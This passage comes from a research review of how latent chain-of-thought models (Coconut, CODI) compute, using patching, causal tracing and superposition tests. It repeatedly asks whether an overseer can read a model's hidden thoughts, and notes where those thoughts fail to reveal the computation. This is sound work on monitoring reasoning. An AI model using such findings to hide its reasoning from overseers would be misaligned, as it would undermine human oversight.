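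| Position | Recovery after a patch (%) | Accuracy when only this position is open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Begin-thought marker | 100 | 4.9 |
| Latent position 1 | about 80 | 87 |
| Latent position 2 | about 70 | 97 |
| Latent position 3 | 0 | 94 |
| Latent position 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Latent position 5 | 0 | 47 |
| Latent position 6 | 0 | 28 |

The figures in the first column are approximate and depend on which layer is patched. The full recovery at the begin-thought marker comes from a patch after the second layer, and the 70% recovery at latent position 2 comes from patches in the earlier layers.

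From latent position 3 onwards, the value is readable, but changing it no longer changes the answer. In the example, the altered run has a 9 where the clean run has a 5. Copying the clean vector into latent position 3 puts a 5 there, and a probe would presumably find it, but the model still answers 37. An overseer who read the thought at that position would misjudge what the model was about to say.

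Liang and Pan conclude that the causally relevant computation happens early. Yet latent position 3 can supply almost all the information needed at the answer marker when the knockout blocks the other sources. The two results are compatible if the model stores several copies of the value. In the patched run, the begin-thought marker and the first two latent positions still hold the 9, so the 5 at latent position 3 is outnumbered. In the knockout, every copy is a 5, and the answer marker can attend to only one of them.

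Copying also gives early patches an advantage. A 5 inserted at the begin-thought marker passes into thought 1 and can spread from there to every later position, but a 5 inserted at latent position 4 can't change the copies before it. The zeros therefore mean that one late copy can't override the earlier ones, though the model may still read the late copies when all of them agree.

The begin-thought marker shows the reverse pattern. The answer marker gains almost nothing from attending to it directly, but a patch there restores every answer, even though later positions can still attend to the false 18 in the question. By the end of the second layer, the begin-thought marker apparently holds everything the model needs from the second input. Probes can also read the 5 there after the second layer, so the model has probably calculated the 5 before the first latent thought enters. In this small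 task, the latent loop may mainly carry the result to positions where the answer marker can use it.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the restored vector contains the second input, 9, with the multiplication done later. Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, then replaced a vector in one problem with the corresponding vector from the other. For example, the inputs 3, 2 and 4 give an intermediate value of 7 and an answer of 29. If the vector taken from this problem contained only the 2, the model would combine it with the 6 from its own question, get 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, and answer 13 × 4 + 1 = 53, which leaves a remainder of 3. If the vector contained the 7, the answer would be 29.

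After a swap at the begin-thought marker, the model gave the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at latent position 1, 71.5% at position 2, zero at position 3, 0.5% at position 5 and zero at position 6. The swap at position 3 still affected about half of the answers, possibly because a mixture of old and new values made the model give some third number. That counts as an effect but not as a recovery of the other problem's answer.

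When Liang and Pan altered the last input instead, patching the latent positions recovered nothing, but patching the answer marker after the second layer recovered everything. This supports what they had inferred from attention, that information goes directly from the last input to the answer marker.

They also repeated the patches on problems with four inputs, which have two intermediate values. When they altered the first or second input, patching early latent positions restored the answer. Patching the end-thought marker worked best for the third input, and patching the answer marker worked best for the fourth. These positions follow the order in which the calculation needs the inputs, so the model seems to do more of the calculation after the begin-thought marker when the task is longer. Most of the models they trained with different random starting points and sizes showed this pattern,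 but in some, only the last intermediate value was readable.

### Restoring the prompt or the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues applied a version of patching called causal tracing to ProsQA and arithmetic word problems. For the altered run, they replaced the whole problem with another from the same dataset that had a different answer. They then restored the clean run's vectors in one place, such as the whole prompt, a single thought or all the thoughts, and measured how far the output moved back toward the clean run's output.

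They don't count correct answers. At each token of the answer, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

The average over the answer's tokens, leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is:", gives one distance for the altered run and one for the patched run. The indirect effect of restoring a site *s* is

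$$\mathrm{IE}(s)=1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If the altered run is at a distance of 10 and the patch reduces this to 2.5, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means the patch completely restored the clean output, and a negative effect means it moved the output further from the clean one.

Dividing the average distances that Aswal and colleagues report for GPT-2 gives the following percentages of the distance removed.

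| Restored vectors | Coconut, ProsQA | CODI, ProsQA | Coconut, arithmetic | CODI, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 90 | 93 | 52 | 60 |
| Most effective prompt token | 65 | 54 | 42 | 44 |
| Begin-thought marker | 7 | 4 | 21 | 18 |
| End-thought marker | 8 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

On ProsQA, restoring the prompt brings back nearly the whole output, and one token alone brings back more than half. Restoring all the latent thoughts together has no effect. This fits the removal experiments, in which most models answered ProsQA equally well without any thoughts. The perturbed version of Coconut is a small exception. It lost 4.2 points when the researchers removed its thoughts, but restoring them produced no recovery. The researchers suggest that averaging over the whole dataset may hide an effect on a few problems.

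On ProsQA, patching the outputs of attention heads or MLPs separately from the full residual stream did have small effects at the thoughts. These effects are some evidence that the thoughts have influence, but they are far too small to explain how the models solve the puzzles.

On arithmetic, restoring one thought had a small effect, but restoring all of them gave the strongest recovery at every layer for Coconut, perturbed Coconut and CODI. The rest of the run still came from a different problem, so the thoughts could steer the answer away from the one that fit the prompt. This is stronger evidence of influence than the damage from deleting thoughts, which might come only from breaking the format. A broken format can't produce the right answer to a problem that isn't in the prompt.

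Pause-as-thought, the control without a latent loop, also recovered best from its thought positions, but only in the later layers. This makes sense because its learned tokens are the same for every problem, so its thought positions can carry information about a specific problem only after attention has moved it there.

The results changed on Llama. When Aswal and colleagues restored all the thoughts, CODI still recovered strongly on arithmetic, but neither version of Coconut did, nor did pause-as-thought. In those three models, patching the end-thought marker in the later layers worked much better. On ProsQA, restoring Coconut's thoughts even moved the output further from the clean one at some layers.

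Coconut on Llama lost most of its arithmetic accuracy when its thoughts were removed, but patching them had only a weak effect. Removal takes away the positions as well as their contents, while a patch changes only the contents. Replacing the thoughts with averages, which also keeps the positions, did much less damage than removal in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests. The patching and averaging results suggest that this model depends more on having latent positions than on the particular vectors that fill them.

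The high scores for the prompt don't show that the thoughts are unused either. In standard causal tracing, the model recomputes everything after the patch, so restoring the prompt can also correct the thoughts, while restoring the thoughts can't correct the prompt. The comparison is therefore a fairer test of whether the thoughts can produce the right answer despite a wrong prompt than of how much each contributes.

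### Zeroing one thought at a time

Patching thoughts jointly can't show whether all six matter equally. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one thought at a time to zero, let the model recompute the rest and measured the share of answers that changed, called the "flip rate". This includes wrong answers that become right. On the 1,319 arithmetic test problems, a flip rate of 0.15 would mean about 198 changed answers. The paper tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, the one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

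Several models had flip rates of around 0.1 to 0.2 or higher on arithmetic, while rates on commonsense questions mostly stayed below 0.1. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's on the same base model, and answers changed less often on stronger base models. Flip rates differed between thoughts and in several cases peaked in the middle of the sequence. Even for the thoughts with the highest flip rates, most answers stayed the same.

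Replacing a thought with a vector of zeros can break a model for reasons unrelated to what the thought contained, as happened in Kshirsagar's chess model. The researchers therefore compared six kinds of replacement on the Llama version of CODI, including averages and random noise. The weaker replacements changed fewer answers, but the answers tended to be sensitive to the same thoughts. So, at least for that model, the ranking of thoughts by sensitivity is more believable than the exact flip rates.

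They also measured how a change to one thought affects the computation at later ones. They zeroed thought *t*, stopped the model at a later step *s*, and used the KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had changed. Averaged over problems, this gives an influence *W*ₜ,ₛ for each pair of steps. After scaling the influences to sum to 1, they calculated the share that falls between neighbouring steps, which they call locality:

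$$\text{locality}=\sum_{s-t=1}\bar W_{t,s}.$$

Six steps make fifteen pairs, five of them neighbours, so the locality would be 0.33 if every pair had the same influence. It was at least 0.6 for models that write out their arithmetic and markedly lower for the latent models, where a change often had a strong effect several steps later. In Coconut, an early thought often influenced the last step most, while CODI's pattern varied more with the base model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* concludes that information can skip over hidden steps.

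The contrast with written reasoning may be exaggerated. The researchers represent each written step by the top-layer vector at its last token, which later positions can't attend to. A latent thought becomes the next input, so every later position can attend to it. Some of the difference in locality could therefore arise because changing a latent thought directly affects more positions than changing a written step's vector. The finding that latent thoughts influence distant steps doesn't depend on this comparison, and it fits a model in which later positions attend to several earlier ones.

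If thought 1 affects the last step directly, an overseer who reads the thoughts as a list, following the changes from one to the next, will miss part of the calculation.

### Comparing the candidate locations

The patching results point to different places depending on the task, the training method and the base model.

| Model and task | Where changes had a large effect | Where they had little or none |
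|---|---|---|
| Coconut and CODI on ProsQA | prompt | latent thoughts, even all together |
| Coconut on arithmetic, GPT-2 | all thoughts together, then the prompt | single thoughts |
| Coconut on arithmetic, Llama | end-thought marker, in the later layers | all thoughts together |
| CODI on arithmetic, GPT-2 and Llama | all thoughts together, then the prompt | single thoughts |
| CODI on three-step templates, Llama | thoughts 3 and 5 | other thoughts |
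| Three-layer CODI, intermediate value | begin-thought marker, latent positions 1 and 2 | latent positions 3 to 6 |
| Three-layer CODI, last input | answer marker | all latent positions |

Two rows about CODI seem to conflict on whether a single thought matters, but much of the difference probably comes from the direction of the patch. Aswal and colleagues put one correct thought into a run on the wrong problem, where the prompt and all the other thoughts favor a different answer. The template experiment puts one wrong thought into a run on the right problem, and it is easier to spoil an answer than to restore it. The templates also fix the number of steps, so each intermediate value always appears at the same thought. In a mixed set of word problems, the important thought may vary between problems, which would shrink the average effect of any one thought.

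In the three-layer model, the early thoughts are the best candidates for where the computation is done. Aswal and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2026), who also describe early thoughts as best for steering the model. But thought 5 matters on the three-step templates, and the most sensitive thoughts in the zeroing experiments are often in the middle. There is no good reason yet to expect the computation to happen in the same place across continuous-thought models.

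A successful patch is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. If a patched-in value leads to the predicted answer, the model must have been able to use that value. A patch that changes nothing is as ambiguous as a removal that does no harm, because the model may have another copy of the value or another route to the answer, as it does at the late positions in the three-layer model.

Patches can also create combinations that never occur in an ordinary run, such as a thought about one problem paired with a question about another. The model may handle these mismatches differently from normal inputs, and even a clear result can be consistent with more than one mechanism.

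CODI's strong recovery on arithmetic, for example, could mean that the model calculates one result after another in its latent thoughts, or that it finishes most of the calculation by the begin-thought marker and uses the thoughts to carry the results to the answer. The three-layer model appears to do the second on its shortest problems. To find out which a larger model does, a researcher would have to find the earliest position and layer at which a patch restores each intermediate value, and check that the value could not already have reached the answer by another path.

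## Whether one latent thought holds several lines of reasoning

A model that reasons in words has to pick one next step and continue from it. Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut avoids this on ProsQA puzzles by keeping several candidate paths in one latent thought, which researchers call superposition. No single sentence would translate such a thought faithfully. A reader who took only its top-ranked word would miss alternatives the model was still following, and one of them might lead to the answer.

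### What counts as superposition

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, give an exact definition for puzzles that can be drawn as a graph. Let *V*ₜ be the set of nodes that can be reached from the starting node in at most *t* links. Thought *t* is then an even superposition if

$$h_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_t|}}\sum_{v\in V_t}u_v.$$

Here *u*ᵥ is the vector that the model looks up for node *v*, and |*V*ₜ| is the number of nodes in the set. The node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so dividing their sum by the square root of |*V*ₜ| gives the thought a length of 1 too. The name comes from quantum mechanics, but the operation is ordinary vector addition.

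The sum contains the nodes that each path has reached but not the paths themselves, and the model needs the links in the question to extend them.

Superposition is easy to confuse with uncertainty about a single path. Just before an ordinary language model writes a word, its top vector might give "brimpus" a probability of 0.6 and "lempus" 0.3. The model could write either word, but it isn't necessarily working out the consequences of both. In a superposition, the next thought would contain what follows from each.

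Finding several numbers in one thought also doesn't show that it holds several lines of reasoning. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, Coconut's fourth thought projected to both 5 and 8, but these are the two factors of one multiplication. Aswal and colleagues also counted how often an arithmetic thought decoded to two or more different intermediate values. This was rare in every model they tested, and in most such cases the values could be parts of one solution.

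### Reading node probabilities from Coconut

Hao and colleagues based their proposal on a test that makes Coconut switch from latent thoughts to words partway through a puzzle. After one thought, the model continues with the second step of the solution, which starts with "Every" and then names a category. They recorded the probability of each category that could come next. If a category's name takes several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

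In the main example from Hao and colleagues, the puzzle says that Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, the model gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus and not from lempus. If the model had kept only the most probable option after the first thought, it would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which examines every node at one distance from the start before moving further out. They interpret the probabilities as the model's estimates of how promising each node is.

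Hao and colleagues added up the probabilities of the one, two and three most probable candidates in each test puzzle. The three totals differed clearly after the first thought and less after the second, so the model seemed to start with several options and then narrow them down. It also separated correct from incorrect nodes more sharply near the end of a path. They argue that postponing a decision helps because early nodes are the hardest to judge.

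But the test mixes latent and written steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut trains on such mixtures until its last stage. We should therefore expect the model to be able to continue in words after one thought and to name a category at the right distance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe agree that the probabilities look like a tree search, but they don't accept that Coconut needs one to solve the puzzle.

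The example doesn't settle whether the first thought held all four categories. A probability of 0.33 for lempus could be ordinary uncertainty about the next word. The later switch to rorpus could mean that the model had kept grimpus as an option, but it could still attend to the whole question, so it could also have worked out the right path from scratch.

### A network that searches by adding vectors

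Zhu and colleagues showed that a transformer could in principle search this way. They chose the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that each latent thought is exactly the sum in their definition. The question lists the links of a graph, each as a source node, a target node and a marker that ends the link. It then gives two candidate destinations and the starting node. The model must output the candidate that can be reached from the starting node.

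In the first layer, each link's marker copies its source and target into separate parts of its vector. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the links whose source it already contains and adds their targets. A final step removes weak traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

For example, suppose a graph has five nodes, R, A, B, C and D, and four links. The model starts at R and must choose between C and D. After one step, it has reached A and B, so thought 1 is (R + A + B)/√3, with a weight of 0.58 on each of those three nodes. The table shows how the second layer treats each link when the model computes thought 2.

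| Link | Source's weight in thought 1 | Attention | Node added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → A | 0.58 | about 1/3 | A |
| R → B | 0.58 | about 1/3 | B |
| B → C | 0.58 | about 1/3 | C |
| D → A | 0 | almost none | none |

The last link ends at A, which is in the thought, but the attention head matches only sources, so it doesn't follow the link backwards. The attention output adds a third each of A, B and C to the existing thought, giving weights of 0.58 for R, 0.91 for A and B, 0.33 for C and almost nothing for D. The final step makes the weights of R, A, B and C equal, so thought 2 becomes (R + A + B + C)/2. When the model compares the two candidates at the answer marker, only C is in the thought.

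A written chain would have to choose between A and B at the start, and go back if it chose A, which is a dead end. The latent model doesn't have to pick one, because it only has to find the nodes one link away from those it already has. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works on any graph up to a fixed size, once the number of thoughts exceeds the longest distance between two nodes. For written chains in a transformer of fixed depth, the best known result needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a written method could use fewer.

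The thoughts in this construction are also easy to read. Comparing thought 2 with each node's vector gives 0.5 for R, A, B and C and 0 for D, so the nonzero values identify every node the model has reached. A reader could use a weighted list like this, although superposition rules out a faithful one-sentence translation.

The construction gives every token a direction at right angles to all the others, so its vectors need at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 entries, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues note that more directions can fit if they are only nearly at right angles, but the tokens in each list would then be less cleanly separated.

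### What a trained two-layer model does

To see what training produces, rather than what can be built by hand, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch with Coconut's staged method. They used ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps and gave each node its own token. The model solved nearly all the puzzles. Of the models that wrote out their steps, one with two layers solved about 75% and one with twelve layers solved 83%.

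They then compared the trained model's attention with the construction. In the example they show, each link marker in the first layer attended almost entirely to its own source and target. For the second layer, they added up the attention each link received across all eight heads, so the scores can exceed 1. The table gives the average score per link as the model produced each thought. A frontier link starts from one of the most recently reached nodes, and an optimal link is a frontier link on the path to the answer.

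| Links | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The first column fits the construction well, since links from the starting node received about 50 times as much attention as links the model couldn't yet use. By the fourth thought, that ratio had fallen to about 2.4, while the optimal link received nearly eight times as much attention as the average usable one. The trained model searches broadly at first and increasingly favours the right path, unlike the hand-built model, which treats every reachable node equally.

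The thoughts followed the same pattern. They resembled the vectors of reachable nodes more than those of unreachable ones, those of frontier nodes more than those of older ones, and those of nodes on the correct path most of all.

The model may favor the correct path because the written solutions it was trained on show only that path. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another model whose target at each stage was a random frontier node. It also solved nearly all the puzzles, and its thoughts resembled the various kinds of node to a similar degree. The original model, though trained only on correct paths, still gave extra weight to frontier nodes on wrong paths. So it developed something like a search without being trained to.

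*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a number μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links whose source it contains. If μ is close to zero, the thought attends to all links about equally and can't search. If μ is very large, the model gives almost no weight to nodes with fewer links from reached nodes, even though the number of links is unrelated to the answer. Suppose two links lead from reached nodes to A and only one leads to B, so that A scores 2μ and B scores μ. After a softmax, A outweighs B by a factor of *e* to the power μ, which is 2.7 when μ is 1 and 148 when μ is 5.

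In their analysis, μ first grows under Coconut's training and then levels off, whereas comparable quantities keep growing in earlier analyses of models without latent thoughts. A moderate μ lets the thought keep both A and B. The analysis covers a simplified second layer with no softmax, takes the first layer's copying as given, and assumes at each stage that the previous thoughts are already evenly weighted superpositions. It explains how a search could continue to develop in a small model, and the measurements of μ during training agree with it, but it does not predict what happens in a large pretrained model.

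### Mixing words in a pretrained model

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in three settings. They count a hidden state as a superposition if it encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. This definition is looser than that of Zhu and colleagues and could include ordinary uncertainty.

One setting needs no training. In a method called Soft Thinking, an ordinary language model computes probabilities for its next token as usual, but then takes in a blend of tokens:

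$$\tilde e_t=\sum_k p_{t,k}\,e_k.$$

The next input is the average of the tokens' input vectors *e*ₖ, each weighted by the token's probability *p*ₜ,ₖ. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "then" a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "so" plus 0.3 times the vector for "then".

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran this test on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Every 50 steps, they replaced the blend with its most likely token and compared the model's hidden vectors with and without the replacement. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical. In the middle layers, the decoded probabilities were also nearly the same.

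This is weak evidence that the model collapses a superposition, because the average blend was already about as uneven as a 95–5 split between two tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the test with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. The middle layers still treated the blend much like its leading token, which is more convincing evidence. Equal blends of three tokens also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 97.1% to 94.0%.

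Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also blended random tokens in a smaller model and found that the decoded probabilities always narrowed sharply in the last layers, except when the model's weights were random. They conclude that training a model to predict the next token makes it settle on one token. That is plausible, but a network with random weights hasn't been trained to favor any token, so its probabilities would stay spread out whether or not this explanation is right.

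Soft Thinking also blends words, but the blends may be unrelated to lines of reasoning. They often combined punctuation marks or words with unrelated meanings. A mix of two kinds of bracket reflects uncertainty about formatting rather than about how to solve the problem.

### Fine-tuned Coconut and its controls

The second setting is Coconut itself, trained on ProsQA starting from a pretrained GPT-2 and from three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent thoughts lowered these models' accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is consistent with the earlier removal and early-stopping tests.

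Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then projected each GPT-2 thought onto the vocabulary and sorted the probability into four groups: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability at first, and the answer overtook it only at the end. In Coconut, the answer had the highest probability from the start. The researchers conclude that Coconut finds the answer in one pass through the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

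The two tests measure different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the probabilities that Hao and colleagues found. Hao and colleagues made the model write its next step, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at what the thought resembled. The thought could contain the answer while the model still writes an intermediate category, as earlier stages of training taught it to do.

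The shortcut may not cover every puzzle. Coconut solved 17 of 500 test puzzles only with its latent thoughts. The thoughts may help on those 17, but the answer received about 25% to 35% of the probability and most of the rest was on unrelated nodes, so this doesn't look like a search either.

Aswal and colleagues repeated the node-probability test of Hao and colleagues on their own GPT-2 models. Coconut showed the same search-like pattern, in which the probability of correct nodes rises with more thoughts and the spread over candidates shrinks. Pause-as-thought, which has the same staged training but no latent loop, showed it too. The perturbed Coconut, which has the loop but a disordered version of the training, showed the reverse, with a high probability for candidates close to the start that fell further along the path. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training rather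 than from feeding thoughts back.

Hao and colleagues had already found that a loop makes little difference to accuracy on ProsQA. Their own pause-as-thought model scored 96.6%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. They suggested that computing capacity may not limit models on this task.

A model without a loop could still hold several candidates at once, for example by extending the search from layer to layer. Another result from Aswal and colleagues counts more directly against superposition. They compared the total probability of all candidates at a given distance with the total for those that lead to the answer. If a thought held rival paths, the first total should be well above the second. The two totals followed each other closely, so most of the probability was on correct nodes. This doesn't rule out rivals in individual puzzles. In the example from Hao and colleagues, lempus received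 the highest probability after one thought, although the path to rorpus runs through grimpus. The test also measures only what the model would write, so it could miss an alternative that the thought contains but the output layer suppresses.

### Models trained only on graphs

An earlier workshop paper, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only Soft Thinking and fine-tuned Coconut, and found no use of superposition in either. In the later version, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues add small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with only 40 different tokens, and find signs of superposition in those models.

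In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the highest probability at the intermediate thoughts, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. The answer replaced both only later. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their trained model. The thoughts also affected accuracy, as the table shows.

| Layers | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Points lost without them | Accuracy without thoughts (%) |
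|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 80.7 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 80.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 42.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 57.1 | 34.1 |

A score of 13.8% is far below what guessing would give, so lost reasoning alone can't explain it. Removal probably also stopped the model from answering in the expected form. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two possible answers, which avoids that problem. The drops of 81 points and at most one point are therefore not directly comparable, though the gap is too large for the different scoring methods alone to explain.

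The result also varied between training runs. Over three runs, accuracy was on average about 65 points higher with thoughts than without them for two-layer models, and 64 points higher for four-layer models. But one of the four-layer models scored 61.8% without its thoughts, so it had probably found a partial shortcut. In models with eight or twelve layers, the gap was much smaller, the correct next node never ranked first, and the answer began to appear at the second reasoning step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had doubted whether the from-scratch result would extend beyond two layers, and these runs suggest that it often doesn't.

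Making the vectors wider improved accuracy much more than adding layers did. This fits the construction, in which each candidate needs its own direction and narrow vectors have too few dimensions to keep those directions distinct.

Even when several alternatives can be read from a thought, the model may not continue from each of them. One informal experiment tested this on the trained model from Zhu and colleagues by adding to a thought the vector of an unreachable node that led to the wrong candidate. On the next steps, the model's attention and thoughts spread along the links from that node, as they would in a real search. When the added vector was strong enough, the thought came to resemble the wrong candidate more than the right one.

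This is the most direct evidence that a thought's contents drive the expansion, but it is rough. The effect held on average but varied widely between graphs, and it faded with the strongest additions. The experimenter compared the thoughts with the two candidates but never checked the model's answers. Some node vectors overlapped, and on graphs with more branches the thoughts favoured the wrong candidate even when nothing had been added. The model seems to have learned an approximation of the hand-built search that works mainly on graphs like those in its training data.

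### Why small and large models may differ

Small models trained only on graphs appear to behave differently from fine-tuned language models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest this is partly because pretraining on text teaches a model to commit to a single next word. But they also trained a two-layer model to write out its steps before teaching it to use latent thoughts, and its thoughts still spread probability over wrong neighbours, only slightly less than before. Practice at predicting words therefore doesn't destroy superposition by itself, at least at this small scale.

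Depth may matter more. A two-layer model can follow only a few links while it reads the question, so it has to use the latent loop. A twelve-layer model can follow more and may have the answer before the first latent thought. That would explain why the twelve-layer models trained from scratch also lost most of the pattern, and why GPT-2, which has twelve layers, does so well on ProsQA without a loop.

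The two explanations predict different results on harder puzzles. If depth explains the result, a fine-tuned GPT-2 should begin to rely on its thoughts when the paths become too long to follow in one pass, and those thoughts might then hold several candidates. If pretraining explains it, each thought should still hold only one. ProsQA can't distinguish the two because its longest paths have only six steps.

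All these tests also look for candidates that are tokens in the vocabulary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that useful parallel exploration would probably happen between whole strategies, such as two ways of attacking a proof, rather than between single tokens. No row of the output matrix corresponds to a strategy, so these tests could fail to detect either strategy in a thought that held two.

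## When the readable steps disappear

The clearest step-by-step traces in latent thoughts come from short arithmetic problems and from models that also learned from written solutions. An overseer would need to know whether the traces also appear with longer problems and with other tasks, training methods and architectures. Much of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can vary one condition at a time and know every correct intermediate value.

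### Longer problems

Liang and Pan gave CODI longer versions of their task, in which each step multiplies a running value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For example, the three-step problem with the inputs 6, 9, 4 and 7 starts at 6, goes through the intermediate values 5 and 21, and ends at the answer, 48.

On three-step problems, both intermediate values became readable in most of the trained models, the 5 at early latent positions and the 21 mainly at the end-thought marker. From four steps on, vocabulary projection and probes reliably found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. They therefore missed at least four of the six intermediate values in seven-step problems, and at least 28 of the 30 in 31-step problems.

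On the 31-step task, Liang and Pan tried between 1 and 20 thoughts, and models with two to seven layers, and the trace stayed about as short. But a full trace with one value per thought was impossible in this test, because there were 30 intermediate values and at most 20 thoughts. A shortage of thoughts explains the missing values less well on five-step problems, where the model had six thoughts for four intermediate values.

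The early numbers still affected the answer. When Liang and Pan altered one of them and then copied vectors from the unaltered run into certain latent positions, the model regained some of its accuracy, though generally less than for later numbers. An overseer who could read only the last intermediate value could not check the steps that led to it.

On word problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found fewer traces for longer solutions. But a longer trace is harder to match because more numbers have to appear, so the two declines may have different causes.

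### Steps that erase earlier information

Liang and Pan's explanation starts with how much the early numbers in the list still affect the final result. Suppose the next number is 10. Running values of 3, 8 and 13 become 31, 81 and 131, which all leave a remainder of 31 after division by 50. All 50 possible running values leave a remainder of 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so a model that has the correct remainder can finish the calculation without the earlier numbers.

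If the model divides by 41 instead, the same three values become 31, 40 and 8. Because 41 is prime, multiplying by 10, or by any other number from 1 to 40, keeps all 41 possible values distinct.

In general, one step maps the *m* possible values onto *m*/*d* new ones, where *d* = gcd(*x*, *m*) is the largest number that divides both the multiplier *x* and the modulus *m*. Exactly *d* old values lead to each new one, because two values *s* and *s*′ give the same result exactly when (*s* − *s*′)*x* is a multiple of *m*, which means they differ by a multiple of *m*/*d*. The 49 possible multipliers modulo 50 divide up as follows.

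| gcd(*x*, 50) | Number of multipliers | Values left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | 2 |

Modulo 50, a random multiplier therefore erases nothing with probability 20/49, or about 41%. The chance that the last *k* multipliers all erase nothing is (20/49)ᵏ, which is 17% for two and 7% for three. Modulo 41, it is always 100%. Liang and Pan infer that the answer modulo 50 depends mostly on a coarse summary of the early list and on the last few numbers, so a model can do fairly well by representing only late values. Modulo 41, the model has to keep the exact running value through every step.

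This measure makes the early numbers seem to disappear faster than they do. Most of the multipliers that merge values only halve the number of distinct values, and a second even multiplier merges nothing more, because no two of the remaining values differ by 25. The early numbers don't stop mattering completely until the product of the later multipliers is divisible by 50, which takes about ten multipliers on average. Erasure can therefore help explain why early values are missing from a 31-step problem, but it only weakly explains why they disappear at four steps.

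Repeating the calculation for other moduli tests the idea more finely than comparing primes with composites. The accuracies in the table are Liang and Pan's, for three-layer models and lists of up to 32 numbers. The averages in the second column follow from the rule above.

| Modulus | Multipliers until earlier numbers stop mattering (average) | CODI (%) | Answer only (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
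| 48 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 100 |
| 45 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 39.9 | 100 |
| 42 | 9.1 | 66.4 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 100 |
| 44 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| 46 | 45.1 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 93.6 |
| 41 | never | 8.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 43 | never | 8.6 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| 47 | never | 8.3 | 2.1 | 90.9 |

CODI's accuracy falls steadily as the answer depends on more of the list. The order holds for all seven composite moduli, including 46, which behaves almost like a prime. This is good evidence that erasure makes the task easier. It is weaker evidence about latent thoughts in particular, since the model trained only to give answers follows the same order. Guessing also gets easier when only a few answers remain possible.

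At modulus 41, accuracy and the readable trace both broke down, and even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded at the latent positions. However, the projections were checked only for the correct value, and this model gave the wrong answer more than 90% of the time. It might have followed a sequence of wrong values that this check would miss.

The trace also failed at modulus 41 on two-step problems. A list of three numbers takes little memory, so something else must make the prime case harder, perhaps learning the multiplication itself. The model that writes its steps also struggled with one of the primes, scoring only 28.7% at modulus 43.

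### The same split without arithmetic

Liang and Pan replaced multiplication with lookup tables to check that the split did not depend on prime numbers. The task has 50 states and eight fixed tables, each of which gives a next state for every current state. The model receives a starting state and a list of tables to apply in order. Some tables never send two states to the same next state, so they erase no information. Others merge the 50 states into anywhere from 1 to 49. The researchers could change the mix of tables to vary how much each problem erased while keeping the rest of the task the same.

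| Steps | All tables merge states | Some tables merge states | No table merges states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | all intermediate values | all | all |
| 5 | all | only late ones | trace collapses |
| 7 and 9 | only the last | only the last | trace collapses |

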